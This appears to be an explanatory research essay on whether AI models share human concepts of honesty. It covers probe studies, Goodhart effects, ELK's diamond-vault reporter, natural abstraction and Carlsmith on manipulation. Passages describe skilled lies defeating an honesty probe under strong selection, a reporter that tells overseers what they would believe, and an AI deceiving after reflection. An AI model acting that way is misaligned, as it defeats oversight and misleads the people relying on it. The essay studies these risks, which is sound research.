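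Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the foundations combine, as concepts should. Some probes were trained to recognise dilemmas between two foundations, such as when a nurse breaks the rules to ease a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for two unrelated foundations. The rest may represent the conflict itself, or just that the dilemmas read more like stories.

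### Do the two studies conflict?

One study reports a match with labels that people gave to posts, and the other reports a mismatch with a theory from moral psychology about how people's moral concerns are grouped. These findings don't conflict, and neither study found the theory's two groups. Their results do differ on sanctity, which stood apart in most of the models that Yu and colleagues studied but often paired with care in the OLMo models. It is hard to say why, because the studies used different models, examples and measures of closeness.

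A model without the two groups may still be like people. Yu and colleagues cite cross-cultural research which found that the relations between foundations vary between societies. The theory may be wrong about how people group the foundations, and if it is, matching it would make a model less like people.

### Whose ratings?

Averages can hide disagreement. If half the raters give a white lie 6 and the other half give it −6, the average is 0, and a model that answers 0 is scored as fully correct even though no rater chose it. Cho and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing actions that most people judge alike, and Yu and colleagues largely avoided it by leaving out posts without a confident label. These choices make the tests cleaner but exclude the cases where people's ideas of a value differ most.

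Individual raters differed even on the clear cases. Selling counterfeit cancer medicine had an average moral rating of −8.14, with a standard error of 0.60 across 41 raters, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Many models' ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the averages, so these models may have matched the averages more closely than some of the raters did. Those raters presumably still had the concept of moral goodness, so having it can't require a close match with the average.

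Complete separation isn't always the right standard either. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. Our judgements about intention seem to depend partly on our moral judgements. Judgements of honesty may too, because they depend on whether a speaker intends to mislead.

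### "Honest" describes and evaluates

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams distinguished "thin" ethical concepts, such as good and right, from "thick" ones, such as courage and treachery. A thick concept applies only if certain facts hold, but applying it also usually involves approval or disapproval. Honesty is arguably thick. When we call a witness honest, we describe how her statements relate to her beliefs, and we normally praise her too.

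Philosophers disagree about whether these two parts can be separated. R. M. Hare thought we could describe the facts in neutral terms and add the praise separately. On his view, an honesty direction that also responds to moral goodness mixes two things, like the earlier direction that combined honesty with formality. John McDowell doubted that the parts could be separated, because someone who didn't grasp the point of the praise might see no pattern in the cases and so couldn't apply the concept to new ones. If he is right, some of the overlap with moral goodness may belong to the concept, and removing it could do damage.

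To test a model, researchers could vary honesty and moral goodness separately.

| | Morally good | Morally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A witness testifies against corruption despite threats | A man tells a murderer where his friend is hiding |
| Dishonest | A woman lies to soldiers to protect refugees | A trader sells fake medicine as real |

People would rate each case for both honesty and goodness, and the two sets of ratings might well be correlated. If so, the model's ratings should be as correlated as people's, not uncorrelated. But if a model called the man dishonest because he betrayed his friend, and most people didn't, it would be confusing honesty with goodness.

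### Having the concept or predicting the word

A model that reproduced all these ratings might only be predicting how people use the word "honest". This is a particular concern with *Value Entanglement*, because its prompts about morality and grammar begin "In this survey", as if the model were one of the respondents.

Williams discussed the similar case of an anthropologist who can anticipate how a community uses a thick concept without sharing its values. She doesn't use the concept to make judgements of her own, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't understand it. If having a concept is an ability, then predicting how people apply "honest" in new and difficult cases is a large part of having the concept of honesty. The anthropologist lacks a commitment to the value, and we can't tell from ratings whether a model has one.

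However, a successful prediction shows little if the test is too narrow. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, but those ratings don't reveal that the model also gives confessions lower ratings for grammar. Having a concept includes knowing what is irrelevant to it, so researchers also have to test judgements that the value shouldn't affect.

Another useful test would use cases that most people judge wrongly. Suppose a story describes a nervous witness who keeps contradicting herself about small details, but a line from her diary shows that she believes what she tells the court. If most readers missed the line and called her dishonest, a model that only predicted their ratings would do the same. A model that applied the concept of honesty would call her honest, and might be able to add that most readers would disagree. Such a test is harder to write for moral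 goodness, because there is no equivalent of the diary that people on every side would accept as settling the matter.

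## When would a close resemblance serve as well as the concept?

For many purposes, something close to the concept of honesty would serve about as well as the concept itself. If a probe flags suspicious answers for a person to read, an occasional false alarm wastes only a few minutes. The difference matters more when a model faces cases unlike any that people have checked, or when someone searches many answers for the ones that score highest for honesty. Such a search can find answers that score well without being honest, even if they are rare.

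### Choosing the answer with the highest score

Suppose a developer has a model write many answers to a question, scores each with an honesty probe and uses the highest-scoring one. Let V be how honest an answer really is, e the probe's error, and U = V + e the score. Suppose V and e are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances 1 and s², respectively.

An answer with honesty v and score u must have an error of u − v. The probability density of this combination is proportional to

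exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/(2s²)).

For a fixed u, this is a bell curve in v, so its mean is at its peak. The peak is where v²/2 + (u − v)²/(2s²) is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives v − (u − v)/s² = 0, and therefore

E[V | U = u] = u/(1 + s²).

If s = 0.5, we divide the score by 1.25, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected honesty of 2.4. If s = 2, we divide by 5, and the same score gives only 0.6. The best of 1,000 answers typically scores about 3.6 with the better probe, which gives an expected honesty of about 2.9, and about 7.2 with the worse one, which gives about 1.4. A perfect probe would give an expected honesty of 3.2. We lose more than half of the possible gain by using the worse probe, but it is still much better than picking an answer at random, and a higher score always means a more honest answer on average.

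This depends on errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the density of large errors falls as 1/x⁴. An answer could score 10 with an honesty of 5 and an error of 5, or with an honesty of 0 and an error of 10. An honesty of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than an honesty of 0, while an error of 5 is only 16 times more likely than an error of 10. Nearly all answers that score 10 therefore have ordinary honesty and a huge error. The table gives the expected honesty for each score.

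| Score | Normal error, s = 0.5 | Normal error, s = 2 | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 0.10 |

With heavy-tailed errors, stronger selection eventually brings expected honesty back towards 0, the average for answers picked at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this happens whenever the error is independent of V and its tail is heavy enough compared with V's. They also proved that expected V grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit.

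Developers often use a score to train a model, not just to pick among its answers, and they usually penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty may not help when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in 10¹⁸ of the original model's answers scores one million. If training raises this to one in 1,000, the average score rises by about 1,000, although the model behaves as before 99.9% of the time. The penalty is tiny because KL divergence, the usual measure of departure, is roughly 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹⁸), or about 0.03.

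Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, which score answers during training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and when the researchers deliberately searched for text with extreme scores, they found that extremely improbable text raised scores only slightly. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the assumption that errors are independent of V is probably false in practice, as they acknowledge.

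It is especially doubtful for honesty, because a good liar tries to give answers that a judge will get wrong. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a skilled lie with an honesty of −3 and a score of 6, and the others follow the normal example with s = 0.5. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is a skilled lie about 1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 almost certainly is. Strong selection is then much worse than choosing at random, and a test on a few hundred ordinary answers could easily miss the problem.

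### Would capable systems arrive at our concepts?

The AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect capable systems to have much the same concepts as people. It holds that everyday concepts summarise the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference to someone across the field, but the tree's height does. Any learner that has to predict the world with limited memory should therefore form similar summaries. Honesty seems to fit this description, because whether a witness was honest can affect the verdict and an appeal years later, when nobody remembers her exact words.

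Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, describes what could happen if the hypothesis were badly wrong. An AI system couldn't reliably follow instructions as people meant them, because nothing in it would correspond to the meanings of the words. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of a human, and might replace us with something that fitted equally well but took fewer resources. If the hypothesis is right, most human concepts can be translated into the system's terms, and these dangers are easier to avoid. Wentworth gives a probability of about 10–20% to the pessimistic view, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

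Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are a small target, and that missing it narrowly could be as bad as missing it completely. In his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a civilisation that has nearly all our values but never gets bored. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, which most of us would consider a terrible waste of the future.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might well have a concept of electrons. He expects AI and human concepts to overlap less when they concern action, and least when their boundaries depend on the thinker. "Easy to understand" sounds like a description of a book, for example, but it depends on the reader's mind, and he thinks human values are like this too. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a system that predicts people will need to represent their values, because those values affect what people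 do, but he saw little reason to expect the system to share them.

The concept of honesty seems to depend on people more than the concept of an electron does, but less than "easy to understand" does. Whether a witness believes her own statement is a fact about her that helps predict what she will do next. But people's expectations of one another partly determine whether her tactful silence counts as misleading. So it wouldn't be surprising if a model agreed with us about plain lies but differed about silences. The evidence that models converge on similar representations is disputed and mostly concerns pictures and captions, so we can't use it to estimate how large the difference would be.

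The harm from a near miss also depends on how hard someone searches for high-scoring answers. An imperfect score lost part of the gain in the normal example, but the same kind of score led to the worst available answers in the example with skilled lies. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a system that maximises a value, and much weaker for one that uses a concept of honesty to check an email before sending it.

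### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe two concepts that could agree on every case people can check. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans might leave the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there.

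To prevent this, developers could train another component, called a reporter, to answer questions from the system's internal state. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer. A reporter that answered correctly in training could be a *direct translator*, which puts what the system has worked out into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person who saw the plan and the video would believe. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

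| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only when the swap happens, and people can't label it correctly if they can't detect it. In Jayabahu's game, where a probe trained on allies failed on rivals, the researcher knew the right labels for rivals and could add them. Here nobody has the right labels for the swap. If the training data includes people's mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. And if the system searches for plans that make the reporter answer "yes", a human simulator can lead it to choose the swap.

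Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and looked for a way each could fail. For example, the person who planned a swap could supply the label, since she knows about it even if observers don't. This would penalise a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The system could still use a trick that no person would understand. AI assistants could help people understand more, but perhaps not everything the system has learned, at least not without far more computing power.

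Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

These failures are possible, but nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce them. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Probes trained on lies that people could recognise also detected models' hidden goals, which is some evidence that the better outcome is possible. But the proposal from Christiano and colleagues leaves border cases aside and requires only correct answers to straightforward questions about the world, so even a perfect translator might not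 settle whether a misleading silence counts as dishonest.

### Concepts before values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. They give the example of an adult and a young child dividing juice. Young children tend to think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. So the adult and child may disagree about what is fair even though both want to be fair.

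Using the same word doesn't show that two speakers share a concept. Rane and colleagues cite W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", which would fit everything the linguist sees. Similarly, an image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background.

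They propose that AI systems should share our concepts at least as well as people share them with one another. This doesn't require a perfect match, since one person may think of a red apple and another of a green one, and they can still talk about apples without trouble. They also propose that we demand more evidence from an AI than from a person, because it has less experience in common with us. They point out that training on human ratings changes what a model does, but nobody knows whether it makes the model's concepts more like ours.

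People can often cooperate without sharing a concept. The adult could pour the juice and let the child choose a glass, and both might be satisfied. But a seller who wanted to please the child with as little juice as possible would use thinner and thinner glasses. The height of the juice is a reasonable guide to its amount in ordinary glasses, but it becomes a terrible one when the seller picks the glasses. The case for sharing concepts is therefore strongest where someone can gain by exploiting the difference, or where a training process can reward doing so.

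Concepts also may not always come before values. McDowell argued that someone who doesn't see the point of praising honesty can't apply the concept to new cases. If he was right, then to learn the concept, a model would have to learn something about the value.

### How people extend a concept

People also face cases that their past use of a concept doesn't settle. Kripke's puzzle about addition is the most general form of this problem, but it also comes up in everyday life, whenever someone wonders if a surprise party involves lying. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there only for himself, says that much of philosophy is dealing with such cases. He says philosophers propose a principle, compare it with their intuitions about unusual cases, and revise one or the other until they fit reasonably well.

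AI systems will have to do this too. A system that tries to be honest will face unfamiliar decisions, partly because it may know far more than the people it talks to. Carlsmith wants such a system to extend our concepts in ways we would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, there may be no single right way to extend our moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but we might still care about extending them in our own way. People also differ in how they reflect, so developers have to decide whose reflection counts, as well as whose values to follow.

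Carlsmith distinguishes the *capability* to do this kind of philosophy from the *disposition* to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues similarly that AI can probably imitate whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. Carlsmith worries more about the disposition. A system might predict perfectly how people would extend the concept of honesty, yet act on a different concept. Even a system that starts out committed to honesty might decide on reflection that honesty is a mistake and begin to deceive people.

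Training the right disposition may be hard because philosophy provides so little feedback. A forecaster eventually learns whether her forecast came true, but no experiment shows whether a white lie is dishonest. Carlsmith suggests collecting good examples of people extending a concept in real situations, and studying how models change their views when they can reflect. He thinks tools for looking inside models would help by letting people evaluate a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

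He also thinks it is easy to exaggerate the problem. He calls a slightly inhuman concept that overlaps heavily with honesty "schmonesty". An AI guided by schmonesty could still be honest in all the cases that matter, as can two people whose ideas of honesty differ a little. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't lie about its motives or kill people. Many border cases matter less than central ones, and an AI that isn't sure can often ask. We also often get everyday questions of honesty wrong without disaster.

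Yudkowsky has argued that nobody could build even a machine that maximised paperclips as we understand them, because it would end up making odd objects that its concept included and ours didn't. Carlsmith replies that a concept has to withstand only as much optimisation as a system actually applies to it. A system that only checks its statements for honesty applies much less than one that tries to be as honest as possible. But he admits that a rule can still create pressure. A system that is forbidden to lie, but would benefit from people believing something false, has a reason to look for whatever is closest to a lie without counting as one, such as Mary's answer about Valentino.

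With manipulation, he thinks small differences could be disastrous. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. A highly capable AI might be able to predict how each person would react to anything it said. It couldn't always ask people what was acceptable, because they might not understand the situation or there might not be time. The wording of the question could also determine their answer, so asking could itself be manipulative. He suspects honesty raises similar problems.

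Manipulation is also a problem for Carlsmith's own standard. If an AI can persuade people to endorse nearly anything, their endorsement is poor evidence that it extended a concept well. The standard has to be what people would endorse without that influence, which is harder to find out. Carlsmith's general plan is to first build AIs that don't go rogue, then get their help with the subtler questions. But he recognises that this may not work for manipulation, because people would already be relying on the AIs' advice.

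### An assistant that keeps a confidence

Suppose a company's AI assistant helps Ana write a job application, and she asks it not to tell anyone. Her colleague Ben then asks the assistant whether she plans to leave. The table gives four possible replies.

| Reply to Ben | Is it false? | Is it meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| "No, she isn't." | Yes | Yes |
| "She has signed up for next year's training course." | No | Yes |
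| "I don't discuss colleagues' plans." | No | No |
| "Yes, she's applying elsewhere." | No | No |

An assistant with our concept of honesty could give either of the last two replies, and its promise to Ana would be a reason to choose the third. An assistant whose concept was "never say anything false" could also mention the training course. One whose concept was "tell people what they want to know" would have to reveal the secret. If Ben had asked only where to find a holiday form, all three assistants would have given the same answer.

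Now suppose developers reward replies that contain no falsehood, keep the secret and leave Ben satisfied. Only the reply about the training course does all three. The honest refusal to discuss colleagues' plans would score lower. A concept that differs from honesty only in allowing misleading truths could therefore work well for years and fail as soon as training began to reward such truths.

Declining to answer can itself reveal the answer. Suppose one employee in twenty is applying elsewhere, and the assistant knows who they are. If it truthfully says "no" about everyone else and declines only when the answer is "yes", Ben can infer that Ana is applying elsewhere when it declines to answer about her. If it declines every time, he should still think the chance is 5%. Many people already do this, including lawyers who won't say who their clients are. A model that worked this out from the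 general idea of keeping a confidence, without having met the example before, would be extending the concept much as a thoughtful person does.

An assistant that runs as many copies is a less familiar case. The copy that talks to Ben may have no access to Ana's conversation, so it could sincerely say that it knows nothing about her plans. This copy is honest by the definition that compares a statement with the speaker's belief. Ben might still feel misled if he thought he was talking to the same assistant that had helped Ana. A press officer whose employer deliberately keeps her uninformed is in a similar position, and we would probably call her honest and her employer dishonest. The comparison suggests that the copy is honest, but that the company should tell employees what the assistant can see.

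Honesty also doesn't settle everything the assistant should do. If Ana had confided that she falsified a safety test, the assistant could honestly decline to discuss it or honestly report it. The choice would depend on a judgment about promises and danger, so even an assistant with a perfect concept of honesty might choose badly.

Researchers could test how a model extends the concept of honesty by giving people and models a series of such cases and changing one fact at a time, such as whether the assistant always declines. They could then check whether the same changes affect both sets of judgements, and whether people accept the model's reasons after hearing the best objections. If thoughtful people still disagreed about the copies, a model's agreement with either group would not show that its concept differed from ours.
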